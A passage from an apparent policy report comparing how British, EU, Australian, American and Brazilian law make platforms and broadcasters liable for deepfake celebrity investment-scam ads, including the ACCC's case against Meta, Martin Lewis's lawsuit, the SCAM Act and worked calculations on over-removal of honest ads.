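Article 8 of the DSA bars governments and courts from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. A national law requiring YouTube to inspect every ad as Clearcast does could be challenged on this ground. Courts can still make narrower orders. In 2019, in an Austrian politician's case against Facebook, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order the removal of identical or equivalent copies of an unlawful post. The presenter could seek such an order against re-uploads of her deepfake,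 but it would not cover a new ad with a different celebrity.

Data protection law may sometimes require a platform to check ads before publishing them. In *Russmedia* (2025), someone had placed an ad on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and gave her phone number. The Court of Justice held that the site had to identify ads containing sensitive personal data before publication and check who was placing them, and that the hosting exemption did not excuse it. A presenter's face is personal data, but sensitive data covers matters such as health, sex life and political opinions, so an investment ad would often contain none.

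The Audiovisual Media Services Directive has separate rules for video platforms. Since its 2018 revision, a platform has had to ensure that ads it markets, sells or arranges itself meet basic standards that also bind broadcasters. This rule covers ads that YouTube sells and shows before a video. If a video's creator sold the ad and built it into the video, the platform only has to take "appropriate measures", because it has less control over the ad.

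These standards do little against investment fraud. They include a ban on hidden advertising and protections for children and health, but no general rule against financial deception. An ad that imitates a news bulletin might break the requirement that viewers can readily recognise advertising, although YouTube could point to its "Sponsored" label. The directive also leaves the hosting exemption in place. A broadcaster cannot use that exemption for the ads it chooses to air, but national law determines whether it must compensate a deceived viewer.

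### Liability after notice in Britain

Britain kept a version of the hosting exemption after leaving the EU. A platform that doesn't know about an unlawful ad has a defence to damages claims and most criminal charges for storing it, but loses that defence if it doesn't act quickly once it learns of the ad. Even then, a victim who sues in negligence faces the same obstacle as a television viewer, because the loss is purely financial.

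The impersonated person may have more leverage. Martin Lewis sued Facebook for defamation in 2018 over dozens of fake ads, including some for investment scams. He dropped the case in January 2019 after Facebook agreed to donate £3 million to the charity Citizens Advice for anti-scam work and to create a tool for reporting scam ads. Because they settled, no court decided how quickly Facebook should have acted, or whether his complaints about earlier ads gave it knowledge of later ones.

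The ban on unauthorised financial promotions applies online too. Before Brexit, an exemption covered many online promotions from companies established elsewhere in the European Economic Area, which helped Google and Meta because both run their European businesses from Ireland. That exemption has gone, but narrower ones remain for companies that only transmit or host other people's promotions. It is unsettled whether a platform that reviews, ranks and targets an ad qualifies for them. The FCA has prosecuted influencers for illegal promotions on social media (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *From Fraudulent Adverts to Corporate Offences*, 2026), but those cases were against the people who made the promotions, so they are of little help in judging whether a platform is liable.

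The Online Safety Act 2023 adds duties to have systems against fraudulent ads, but these are incomplete because Ofcom had not prepared its code of practice on such ads by March 2026. Woods and Antoniou also find it unclear whether advertisers count as "users" under the Act, which affects how far its general duties on illegal content cover social media ads. The Act excludes paid ads on search services from those general duties.

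### Advertising revenue as proceeds of crime

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, a law firm, argues that platforms that take money for scam ads could be prosecuted under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. Platforms use software to estimate how likely an ad is to be fraudulent, and automatically remove only ads that score above a set threshold. The firm cites Financial Times reporting that some ads stayed up even though the software had put the chance of fraud at 90%. An employee who approves a flagged ad and suspects that the payment comes from crime could commit a money laundering offence by helping the company keep the money. Someone who designs the system knowing that it accepts money from suspected fraudsters could also commit an offence.

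Prosecutors would need to show only that the employee had a suspicion, which the Court of Appeal defined in *R v Da Silva* (2006) as a possibility "which is more than fanciful". Since 2023, a company has also been liable for economic crimes that its senior managers commit within their authority. The firm thinks decisions about screening ads are so important to a platform's business that they very probably reach a senior manager.

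The theory works only if the payment was already the proceeds of crime when the platform received it, and a fraudster could buy a first ad with lawfully obtained money. That is less likely for an established call centre, which probably pays for its ads with earlier victims' savings, or for someone spending through a hijacked account. Suspicion also requires a person to have considered the possibility of crime, so a high fraud score is not enough by itself. If nobody looked at the score, prosecutors would have to rely on what managers knew when they set the threshold.

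A platform that sold ad space at a fair price could try to use the Act's defence for people who pay fair value for criminal property, but that defence does not count services that the supplier suspects may help someone commit a crime. A platform would have a safer defence if it reported its suspicion to the National Crime Agency and got consent before taking the money, though this would be hard to manage for millions of ads. The firm cites no prosecution of a platform under this theory, and thinks action against individual employees may be unlikely.

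Britain's newer offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, is harder to apply to a platform that shows scam ads. It makes a large company liable when an employee, agent or other person acting on its behalf commits fraud to benefit the company or its clients. An advertiser is normally the platform's customer and does not act on its behalf. The platform might be liable if a reseller that signs up advertisers on its behalf took part in the fraud.

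### Google's win in Australia

Australia has no equivalent of Section 230. In *So, you've been scammed by a deepfake*, an article republished by Property Update, the law professor Jeannie Marie Paterson points out that most common-law countries lack one. In Australia, a platform has to defend itself under the same ban on misleading conduct that applies to a television station.

The main precedent is the High Court of Australia's *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013). The commission, Australia's consumer regulator, had sued Google over search ads that appeared between 2005 and 2008. People who searched for "Harvey World Travel", for example, could see an ad headed "Harvey Travel" that took them to a rival, STA Travel. The trial judge ruled for Google, and an appeal court ruled for the commission. The High Court then unanimously ruled for Google, holding that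 the advertisers had created the ads and that ordinary users would not think Google had endorsed their claims.

One disputed feature was keyword insertion, which could put a user's search term in an ad's headline if the advertiser had chosen that term. The Australian Government Solicitor's *High Court finds Google not responsible for misleading 'sponsored links'* (2013) explains that the court saw this as a technical facility and compared Google's role with that of newspapers and broadcasters. The result might have been different if Google had written part of an ad, or if ordinary users had not realised they were looking at advertising. Karen mistook the two Facebook ads she saw for news stories, but her mistake alone would not be enough, because the court considers how ordinary, reasonable users would understand an ad.

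If a platform itself misled users, it could try to use the defence for publishers of ads. Three of the judges suggested that it might then have to prove it had an appropriate system to show that it neither knew nor had reason to suspect the ad was misleading. A television station does something similar when it produces its clearance records.

### The ACCC's case against Meta

In 2013, the ACCC did not argue that Google had been knowingly involved in the advertisers' wrongdoing, so that basis for liability went untested. It is making that argument against Meta. Fortune (2022) reported that the ACCC sued in March 2022 over Facebook ads that used public figures to promote fake cryptocurrency investments, and that one person had lost more than A$650,000. According to Startup Daily's *Here's why Facebook could be found liable for celebrity crypto scam ads*, the ads ran in 2019 and featured people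 such as the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and the television presenter David Koch. They linked to fake news articles, so the case concerns false endorsements generally and would also apply to deepfakes.

Most of the litigation so far has been about how the ACCC may frame its case. In August 2024 a judge struck out its statement of claim, and the ACCC then limited the alleged breaches to 245 identified ads. Meta tried to have the new version struck out too, but the Federal Court of Australia let it go ahead in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

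The ACCC says Meta's own conduct was misleading each time one of the 245 ads appeared. It points to Meta's targeting, its assurances to users, and its failure to add warnings or adopt reasonable safeguards. With this argument, the ACCC does not have to show that Meta made or endorsed the advertisers' claims. The ACCC also alleges that Meta itself made misleading representations.

The ACCC's accessory claim against Meta depends on what Meta knew. The ACCC argues that Meta knew it had a continuing problem with celebrity scam ads, and that its review system had processed the content of each ad shortly before it appeared. It wants the court to combine the two and treat them as the company's knowledge, but does not say that any employee knew a particular ad was false. Meta replies that an accessory must know that the specific ad is misleading when it runs. The ACCC accepted that its approach was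 somewhat novel, and the judge left the question for trial.

If the ACCC wins on this point, a platform could be liable for an ad nobody had reported, and victims could also seek damages from the platform as an accessory. If Meta wins, a victim suing on this basis would usually have to show that somebody had alerted the platform to that particular ad, much as in Europe.

That decision may not come soon. In February, Maddocks' *Misleading or deceptive advertising* (2026) reported that the court had scheduled a case management hearing for March but had not set a date for the final hearing. In July, Sinha's *Is consumer law becoming the ACCC's tool of choice against Big Tech?* (2026) still counted Meta among the targets of the ACCC's active consumer law cases.

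Forrest also began a private criminal prosecution of Facebook in February 2022 under Australia's money laundering provisions, an approach similar to the British proceeds-of-crime theory. Federal prosecutors took over the case and dropped it in 2024 for lack of evidence.

### Broadcaster and platform compared

The liability gap between platforms and broadcasters is wide in the United States, where a platform can often defeat a claim even after ignoring a warning. In Britain, the EU and Australia, both can be liable for an ad they know to be fraudulent, so they differ mainly in how ads are checked beforehand and how the rules are enforced. In British television, an advertiser must prove the presenter's consent before the ad airs, while a platform can rely largely on its own automated review.

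Platforms in Britain face higher maximum fines than broadcasters. For Meta, the maximum of 10% of worldwide revenue would be about $20 billion on its 2025 figures. But Ofcom would have to show that the platform's systems fell short of its legal duties, whereas a single misleading ad puts a broadcaster in breach. The Australian maximum in the table applies to certain false claims, such as invented endorsements, made since November 2022. For the 2019 ads, Startup Daily gives a lower maximum of A$10 million, three times the benefit or 10% of annual turnover, whichever is largest.

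| Country and company | Checks before the ad runs | What triggers liability | Who can sue or fine | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US broadcaster | FCC expects reasonable checks on ads and advertisers | Knowledge, recklessness, an obvious danger or vouching for the product | Viewers, the presenter, FCC, FTC | Loss of licence; no general cap on damages |
| US platform | No general federal requirement | Material contribution to the fraud, its own broken promises or a federal crime | Federal prosecutors; others if their claim falls outside Section 230 | None where Section 230 applies; otherwise depends on the claim |
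| EU broadcaster | Vary by country | Breach of advertising standards or national liability rules | National regulators; viewers where national law allows | Set by each country |
| EU platform | No general duty to monitor | Failure to act on knowledge, or breach of DSA duties | Victims under national law, national regulators, European Commission | 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the DSA |
| UK broadcaster | Clearance of every ad | Any breach of the BCAP Code, even if a forgery fooled the station | Ofcom; FCA for illegal promotions; viewers in rare cases | For most television licences, £250,000 or 5% of qualifying revenue if greater; loss of licence |
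| UK platform | Own review; no outside clearance | Failure to act on knowledge, inadequate systems, possibly money laundering | Ofcom, FCA and other prosecutors, the presenter; victims in rare cases | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue if greater; unlimited fines for crimes |
| Australian broadcaster | ClearAds review for commercial television | Misleading conduct, unless the station proves the publisher's defence | ACCC, the financial regulator ASIC, viewers | A$50 million, three times the benefit or 30% of turnover during the breach, whichever is greatest |
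| Australian platform | Own review; no outside clearance | Its own misleading conduct, or knowing involvement in the advertiser's | ACCC, ASIC, victims | Same as for a broadcaster |

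## The case for making platforms answer for ads as publishers do

Many people who want to close the liability gap argue that a company that takes money to show an ad should answer for it as a publisher would, even if it need not answer for what users post for free. They base this argument on what a platform does when it sells an ad and on who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost.

### Why payment might matter

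Martin Lewis compared a social network to a pub in evidence to MPs and peers, recorded in the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). The landlord may not be responsible for what customers say to each other, but is responsible for what the pub serves. In Lewis's view, a platform that sells an ad is serving it. The Liberal Democrats, a British opposition party, have likewise compared YouTube with television.

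The mining billionaire Andrew Forrest makes a similar argument in his Californian lawsuit against Meta. His lawyer told the court in April 2026 that Section 230 was never meant to give immunity to a company's own advertising business, LatestLY reported. The text of Section 230 does not distinguish ads from other content, so his argument relies on the law's purpose.

Selling an ad also gives a platform chances to intervene that it doesn't have with an ordinary post. The platform reviews the ad, auctions the space and picks the audience, and it can refuse the ad at any point. Rocio Concha of Which? told the committee that each ad involves a transaction, so the platform has an opportunity to ask questions.

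Before Concha gave her evidence in 2021, Which? tested how closely platforms checked advertisers by inventing a brand of water and a hydration advice service. Google and Facebook ran the ads after minimal checks, showing them 100,000 times in the first month. People who searched Google for hydration advice saw the fake service above the National Health Service. Because the test is that old and the ads were not for investments, it is only weak evidence of how platforms check financial ads now.

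The platform earns money from the ad whether or not the investment exists. Lewis and Anabel Hoult, the chief executive of Which?, made this point in a letter to the prime minister, published in full in *Martin Lewis* (White, 2026). They wrote that platforms blame technical difficulties for scam ads when the real cause is a lack of incentive. If platforms had to pay for victims' losses, they would have a financial reason to turn suspicious advertisers away.

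Victims can rarely sue the fraudster, who may be using a stolen account and a call centre in another country. The platform is easy to find and can afford to pay. That alone would not justify making it liable, so supporters of liability also need to show that the platform could have prevented the loss.

In an article for The Point, Anya Schiffrin and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia University rely on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. He argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, a party that economists and lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. Schiffrin and Stiglitz write that governments don't expect shoppers to identify poisoned aspirin, and that it makes no more sense to expect social media users to identify deepfakes.

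The platform is a strong candidate because it could check each ad once, in less time than viewers would spend checking it separately. The 143 Sunak ads reached up to 462,000 people, or about 3,200 per ad. Suppose, hypothetically, that each viewer spent two minutes checking the offer and a platform reviewer needed twenty. Viewers would then spend about 108 hours in total on each ad, and the reviewer would take less time than they did on any ad with more than ten viewers. The platform would have to check honest ads too, but so would viewers, who can't see who paid for an ad or what else that account has run.

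Calabresi's principle does not always place liability on the platform. Karen's bank also had a chance to stop her payments, and Schiffrin and Stiglitz include banks and makers of deepfake software in the chain that sells a scam. They single out Meta because it receives complaints, sees patterns across many accounts and controls the system that delivers the ads. Their argument does not require a platform to be a publisher. They cite the law professor Catherine Sharkey, who has pointed to rulings in which courts treated Amazon as potentially liable for unsafe goods that other companies sold on its site.

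### Martin Lewis's case against Facebook

Lewis first learned of the fake ads when an elderly man who had lost £19,000 wrote to demand his money back. The man was so sure Lewis had taken it that he refused Lewis's help. Lewis told the committee he tried the police and Action Fraud, Britain's fraud reporting service, but could not report a crime because he had not lost money himself. The ASA told him it could not deal with scammers who would not reply to it.

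Martin Lewis sued Facebook for defamation in April 2018, after more than 1,000 scam ads using his name or image had appeared on the site in a year (Mason, 2019, *Martin Lewis settles lawsuit as Facebook agrees to donate £3m*). He could have sued the advertisers but chose to sue Facebook as publisher (Lewis Silkin, *Martin Lewis and Facebook settle scam ads defamation claim*). To win, he had to show that the ads had caused or were likely to cause serious harm to his reputation, and that Facebook was liable for them. He also had to establish that the case belonged in a British court (ITPro, *MoneySavingExpert founder to sue Facebook over Bitcoin ad 'scams'*). Lewis said that Facebook called itself a platform but was "being paid to publish, promulgate, and promote" frauds.

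Defamation law suited the problem poorly because it protects the reputation of the person in the ad. A win would have returned nothing to the man who lost £19,000, though Lewis's lawyers told Lewis he might get £50,000. By his account, the cabinet minister responsible for digital policy said legislation would be too difficult and urged him not to settle, so that a court could decide whether Facebook was a publisher. Lewis replied that this was the minister's job and that he would not do it at his own risk.

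Under the January 2019 settlement, Facebook paid his legal costs and donated £3 million to Citizens Advice, with £2.5 million in cash and £500,000 in Facebook ads. It also agreed to hire a team to handle reports from the new scam-ad tool.

Lewis had objected to Facebook waiting for other people to find the ads, and the tool did not change that. He told the committee that he could not report most of the ads with his face on them because Facebook never showed them to him. Concha said only 30% of Facebook users knew about the tool, and that more than a quarter of scam victims who had reported an ad to Facebook said it stayed up.

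### American bills on paid content

Section 230 is the first obstacle in the United States to making platforms answer for ads as publishers do. The SAFE TECH Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2021 and again in February 2023, would have ended Section 230's protection for "ads or other paid content", according to *Legislation to Reform Section 230 Reintroduced in the Senate, House* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2023). Congress passed neither version, and the second lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

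The SAFE TECH Act would have covered much more than advertising, because a company that charges a blogger a monthly fee to host a website has also accepted payment to make speech available. In *SAFE TECH Act (2023)*, the Free Speech Coalition, the adult entertainment industry's trade association, predicts more censorship because services that take payments would be liable for what they publish.

If the immunity ended, a victim would still need a claim under some other law to hold a platform liable. Under *Pittman*, a newspaper has no duty to check its ads, so if courts treated Facebook like the Wall Street Journal, a victim would probably still lose unless Facebook had been warned, had ignored an obvious danger or had vouched for the investment. The change would matter most for victims who answered an ad after the real presenter had complained. It would also make early dismissal less likely,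 giving victims a better chance of finding out what the platform knew.

Some supporters want victims to have more than that. Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf argues in *We have to be able to hold tech platforms accountable for fraud*, which the Irish Times republished in November 2025, that victims should be able to sue platforms for everything they lose. He writes that Meta could reject any financial ad unless the advertiser proved to a very high probability that it was legitimate, and that one would expect this of any publisher. British broadcasters come close to that standard, but even they seldom owe viewers compensation, so Wolf's proposal would make platforms owe victims more than most publishers do.

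A newer U.S. Senate bill, the *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act* (2026), or SCAM Act, moves in that direction. It would make it illegal for a platform to show a fraudulent or deceptive commercial ad if the platform accepted payment for the ad and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Those steps include verifying the advertiser's identity before the ad runs and using both software and human reviewers to detect fraud. The platform would have 72 hours to investigate a report, then 24 hours to remove an ad it found to violate the act.

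Under the bill, victims could sue for their actual losses, and a court could triple the award if the platform acted wilfully or knowingly. Section 230 would not block their claims. A platform would be presumed to have taken reasonable steps if the FTC had approved its detection programme and the platform could show that it was following the programme and funding it properly. Fox Rothschild's *Congress targets scam ads on social platforms* notes that the bill is aimed at the business of selling ads, not at what users say.

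If it became law, the SCAM Act would partly reverse the American liability gap. A platform could owe damages for failing to check an advertiser, while a television station that failed to do so generally would not. The bill covers only services that are mainly forums for users' content, so it would apply to Facebook and probably to YouTube, but apparently not to ads on a search engine.

Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican, introduced the SCAM Act in February 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. Senator Peter Welch joined as a supporter in March, according to his office's *Welch Joins Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on Online Scams* (2026). The committee held a hearing that month on whether to change Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026).

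A separate bill would repeal Section 230 altogether two years after becoming law. *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2025) presents it as a way for anyone harmed online to sue. The bill would also cover unpaid posts, so it goes much further than Lewis's pub comparison would justify.

### Brazil's presumption of fault

Brazil has already adopted a special rule for paid ads. Under Article 19 of its 2014 internet law, a platform was generally liable for other people's content only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that this gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Platforms can now be liable for most illegal content once somebody has notified them, and for paid ads and boosted posts even without notice.

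The Supremo Tribunal Federal's summary of its own ruling, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025), explains that the law presumes a platform knew an ad was illegal because the platform approved it. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil Supreme Court ruling redefines framework for platform liability* observes that the court seems simply to link knowledge to direct income from the content. This criticism has some force, since an automated system can approve an ad and collect the money without any employee seeing it. But the platform, not the victim, holds the records of what was checked, so it is reasonable to ask the platform to prove its case.

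The court revised the rule on 17 June 2026. It replaced the "presumption of liability" with a "rebuttable presumption of fault" and declared the decision final, according to Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers*. The rule applies from 5 August 2025. The final text, which Toffoli set out in *Proposta consolidada*, also rules out strict liability (liability without fault).

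If a Brazilian loses money to the deepfake presenter ad on Monday, before anyone has reported it, the platform is presumed to be at fault, whereas a victim in the EU would probably have no claim against it. In Brazil, the platform can escape liability only by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to make the ad unavailable. Because that defence concerns removal, a platform that found the ad itself and took it down on Tuesday might avoid paying for Monday's loss. The court set no deadlines, so judges will have to decide what counts as a reasonable time.

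A government decree that took effect on 20 July 2026 requires platforms to take measures to block illegal paid ads, among other new duties, according to TozziniFreire's *Brazil New Platform Liability Decrees*. Platforms must also keep information about each ad for a year after it stops running, according to TozziniFreire's *Regulation of digital platforms expands providers’ obligations*. These records could help a victim show who bought the ad.

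### Few ads for everyone, or many ads for a few

The comparison with television is weakest on volume. A station has a limited number of advertising slots and shows each ad to everyone watching, so Clearcast can examine every ad. A platform shows a vast number of ads, many of them to small groups. Wolf found his likeness in more than 1,700 ads on Facebook and Instagram, which reached over 970,000 people in the EU, or about 570 people per ad.

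Checking each ad individually is expensive relative to what the platform earns when audiences are small. If a reviewer costs £15 an hour and spends twenty minutes on each ad, each review costs £5. The Sunak ads cost about £90 each, so a review would cost 6% of the ad's price. At the same rate of 2.8 pence per person reached, an ad that reached 570 people would cost £16, and the review would cost 31% of that. Honest small businesses would bear much of the cost of reviews because they also buy cheap ads.

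Schiffrin and Stiglitz reply that a platform's profits grow with its scale, so even large spending on prevention would reduce those profits only slightly. This argument is less convincing for cheap ads, because a reviewer takes as long to check a £16 ad as a £90 one. Lewis answers that a company making billions from advertising should pay people to check the ads if its technology isn't good enough.

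A better reply is that many of these ads are near copies. The 1,700 ads were slight variations on at least three deepfake videos and a number of altered photographs. Once a reviewer had identified the originals, software could catch much of the rest. Wolf reports that deepfakes of him disappeared after Meta enrolled him in a facial recognition system, and he concludes that Meta can stop such ads when it is determined to. This is only one case, and an easy one, because Wolf never gives investment advice. Lewis is also easy to protect, because he does no ads. He accepts that celebrities who endorse real products are harder to protect, since somebody would have to confirm each deal.

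Lord Knight, a member of the committee, pointed out that automated agencies place many online ads, so a site may not know what it is showing until the ad appears. Lewis agreed that this was a serious problem. He had seen newspaper websites report on his campaign with a fake Martin Lewis ad beside the article. A newspaper is a publisher, but a rule based only on payment could make it liable for an ad that somebody else's software selected. Meta has less of an excuse on Facebook, where it sells the space and reviews the ads itself.

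Small audiences also make it harder for outsiders to catch a fraud. If the deepfake ad ran on television, the real presenter, her colleagues and the regulator could see it, and one of them would probably complain within hours. On Facebook it might reach only retired people interested in savings. A platform that waits for complaints is more likely to miss the most narrowly targeted ads, so it has more reason than a broadcaster to check them in advance.

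Lewis told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that some sophisticated scammers would always get through, and that he would accept this if platforms were doing their best. By that standard, a platform that had checked an advertiser properly and still been fooled would owe the victim nothing. The SCAM Act's defence of reasonable steps is closer to this position than Wolf's full reimbursement.

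## The case for keeping liability limited to ads the platform has been told about

Martin Lewis accepted that some sophisticated scammers would get past even a diligent platform. Opponents of publisher liability conclude from this that a platform should answer only for scam ads it knew about and left up, which is roughly the rule in Britain and the EU. Many defenders of Section 230 go further and want to protect the platform even after a complaint, as American courts have done since *Zeran*. Both groups think liability for every ad would punish the wrong party and drive out honest advertisers.

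### The platform as a target of the fraud

The fraudster makes the video, invents the returns and takes the money. He usually has to deceive the platform as well as the viewer, by using a stolen account or cloaking his website. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes their makers were letting them age so that they would look established when used.

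In February 2026, Meta also announced lawsuits against four groups of advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam (Meta, 2026). One defendant, Shenzhen Yunzheng Technology, had allegedly used celebrities' images to draw people in the United States, Japan and elsewhere into supposed investment groups. Meta sent warning letters to eight marketing consultants who had offered services such as restoring banned accounts or renting out trusted ones. All eight had once belonged to Meta's partner programme, so Meta had approved some of the people who later helped clients evade its checks.

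These lawsuits show that Meta can pursue fraudsters whom a victim like Karen could never trace. They are weaker evidence that Meta should be free of liability, because a company can be Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider even if somebody tricked it.

Meta says it already has a commercial reason to act against scam ads. David Agranovich, its director of global threat disruption, told reporters that scams undermine trust in the advertising its business depends on, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. Honest advertisers also want scams removed, since a bank can lose an ad auction to a fraudster whose ad attracts more clicks. But the platform collects the fraudster's payment immediately, while any loss of trust builds slowly and is hard to trace to a particular ad.

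### Meta's countermeasures

Software reviews every ad on Meta's services, which run millions of ads a day. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access to Compromised Accounts* (2024) introduced a further check for fake endorsements. If the software flags an ad as a possible scam and the ad contains the face of a public figure at risk of impersonation, it compares that face with the person's profile pictures. A match alone doesn't prove that the ad is a scam, because the celebrity may really have endorsed the product, so Meta must also confirm that it is one.

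This programme now protects the images of more than 500,000 public figures. During testing, it more than doubled the volume of fraudulent celebrity ads that Meta caught, according to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*. That is a substantial improvement, but the figure doesn't measure how many ads still got through. An ad that raises no suspicion at the first step never reaches the face comparison.

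Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company removed more than 159 million scam ads, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and 10.9 million accounts associated with criminal scam centres. In a later operation with the US Department of Justice, the Thai police and other companies, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other assets and shared intelligence that contributed to 63 arrests. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) adds that reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 15 months.

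The 92% figure implies that people reported nearly 13 million of the ads before Meta removed them. It excludes scam ads that Meta never removed, and it doesn't measure how many people saw an ad before it came down. It would also rise if Meta ignored more of the reports it received. According to internal documents described in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid scam reports in 2023. The fall in reports could mean that there were fewer scams or that people had stopped bothering to report them.

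### How liability could drive out honest ads

A platform that had to repay every victim could lose far more from one fraudulent ad than it earned from an honest one. The Sunak ads cost about £90 each. Suppose a fraudulent ad at that price cost one viewer £2,350, the amount Karen lost, and the platform had to repay it all. Even if the whole £90 were profit, the platform would lose money on average by running any ad with more than a 3.8% chance of being fraudulent (90 divided by 2,350). It would therefore refuse an ad that was 95% likely to be honest. The advertiser would lose customers, but the platform would bear none of that loss.

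If liability began only after notice, the platform could run this ad without risking the £2,350 until somebody reported it. The Eleventh Circuit had a similar concern in *Braun* when it refused to make magazines investigate their advertisers.

New businesses are most at risk from this caution. A bakery placing its first ad has no advertising history and perhaps an empty page, much like a fraudster's new account. Stricter software could therefore reject the bakery's ad but accept one from a fraudster using a hijacked account, which may have years of ordinary posts.

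Even accurate software can reject many honest ads when fraud is rare. Suppose a platform reviews one million ads with software that catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest ads, and the platform rejects everything the software flags. If these two rates stay the same however common fraud is, the number of honest ads rejected for each scam caught depends on the share of ads that are fraudulent.

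| Share of ads that are fraudulent | Scams rejected | Scams missed | Honest ads rejected | Honest share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 1% |

The last column is *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*], where *p* is the share of ads that are fraudulent, *d* the share of scams caught and *f* the share of honest ads wrongly flagged. When one ad in a thousand is fraudulent, the platform rejects more than ten honest ads for every scam it stops, but when one in ten is fraudulent, it rejects fewer than one honest ad for every ten scams it stops.

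Platforms do not publish the share of their ads that are fraudulent, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closest to the truth. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) does give "enforcement precision", the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, which averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Those figures cover content in general, and the rate for ads could be quite different. If 9% of the ads Meta removed as scams in 2025 were removed by mistake, Meta took down more than 14 million lawful ads.

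Counting ads also leaves out how much each mistake costs. If each scam in the table would have cost one person £2,350, rejecting the 950 scams in the first row would save about £2.2 million. The 9,990 honest ads rejected with them would have to be worth more than £223 each to their advertisers and customers to outweigh that saving. In the second row, the rejected honest ads would have to be worth more than £2,255 each. These estimates overstate the savings if fraudsters resubmit the rejected ads and some get through.

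Critics of the over-removal argument can also propose strict checks only for ads in which a famous person recommends an investment. Fraud is probably much more common among these ads than among ads for bakeries, so a smaller share of rejections would be mistakes. The SCAM Act would further reduce the incentive to refuse doubtful ads, because a platform that had taken reasonable steps would not owe the £2,350. Over-removal is therefore a strong objection to Martin Wolf's proposal to make platforms repay everything victims lose, but a weaker one to a duty to check investment ads carefully.

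Satire and news are harder to protect. A newspaper might pay to promote an article about fake Martin Lewis ads, illustrated with a frame from one of them. A comedian might advertise a show with an obviously altered clip of a prime minister. Software that recognises the clip or the face would flag both, and a person would have to work out what each ad meant.

### Ending lawsuits early

American defenders of Section 230 care about when a case ends as well as who wins it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, distinguishes between immunity from liability, which a company can establish at the end of a case, and immunity from suit, which should spare it the case altogether. The EFF sees Section 230 as immunity from suit, because a small website may be unable to afford the litigation even if it would eventually win.

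For scam ads, the best version of this argument is that most victims who sued a platform as a publisher would probably lose anyway under *Pittman*, so early dismissal saves both sides the expense of a longer lawsuit. But early dismissal can also end a stronger case, such as one in which the platform ignored the presenter's complaint, before the victim has seen any internal documents.

A recent ruling has made this protection less dependable. In *California v. Meta*, a case about social media addiction, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform cannot immediately appeal when a trial court denies it Section 230 immunity. Meta may have to exchange evidence, and possibly go to trial, before an appeals court considers its immunity. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) warns that services will respond by deleting posts after baseless legal threats,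 filtering them in advance or no longer hosting other people's speech. These concerns carry less weight for scam ads, because the US Constitution does not protect fraudulent advertising, but they still matter for honest ads that a cautious service might refuse.

Defenders also point to the ruling that led Congress to pass Section 230. After anonymous users of the online service Prodigy accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy for libel. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. Stratton Oakmont's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. The ruling gave services a reason not to moderate and showed how a dishonest company could use liability to suppress warnings about itself. A rule that treats approval of an ad as knowledge of its contents, as Brazil's does, could similarly discourage platforms from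 reviewing ads, because those that did would face more liability than those that didn't. A duty to take reasonable steps avoids this, since a platform could not meet it by doing nothing.

### Why payment might not matter

Supporters of publisher liability treat payment as the main difference between an ad and an ordinary post. Defenders of immunity reply that a platform learns little about an ad's honesty from being paid to run it, because the space is sold by automated auction and a fraudster's payment looks the same as a bank's.

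The advertiser also decides what to say, even if the platform supplies the tools. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that a tool is neutral if it works the same way for lawful and unlawful ads. They cite *Goddard* and *Suddeth*, a March 2026 ruling for Meta, to support the view that a platform keeps its immunity when it suggests keywords or finds a receptive audience. They would extend this reasoning to software that writes ads from an advertiser's instructions. A federal court in California disagreed on the same day as *Suddeth*, letting investors in *Bouck v. Meta* pursue a claim that Meta's software had itself generated fraudulent text and images.

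Meta relies on Section 230 immunity in a lawsuit that the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, brought over paid scam ads. It also argues that users accepted terms of service that didn't guarantee its products would always be safe. Winters (2026), in *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit*, objects that Congress meant Section 230 to support open communication, and that Meta wants to turn it into blanket protection for ads that it targets and sometimes helps to create. Meta's argument about its terms also makes its countermeasures less reassuring, because if it never promised users safety, it can cut those measures back without breaking a promise.

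### How far one notice can reach

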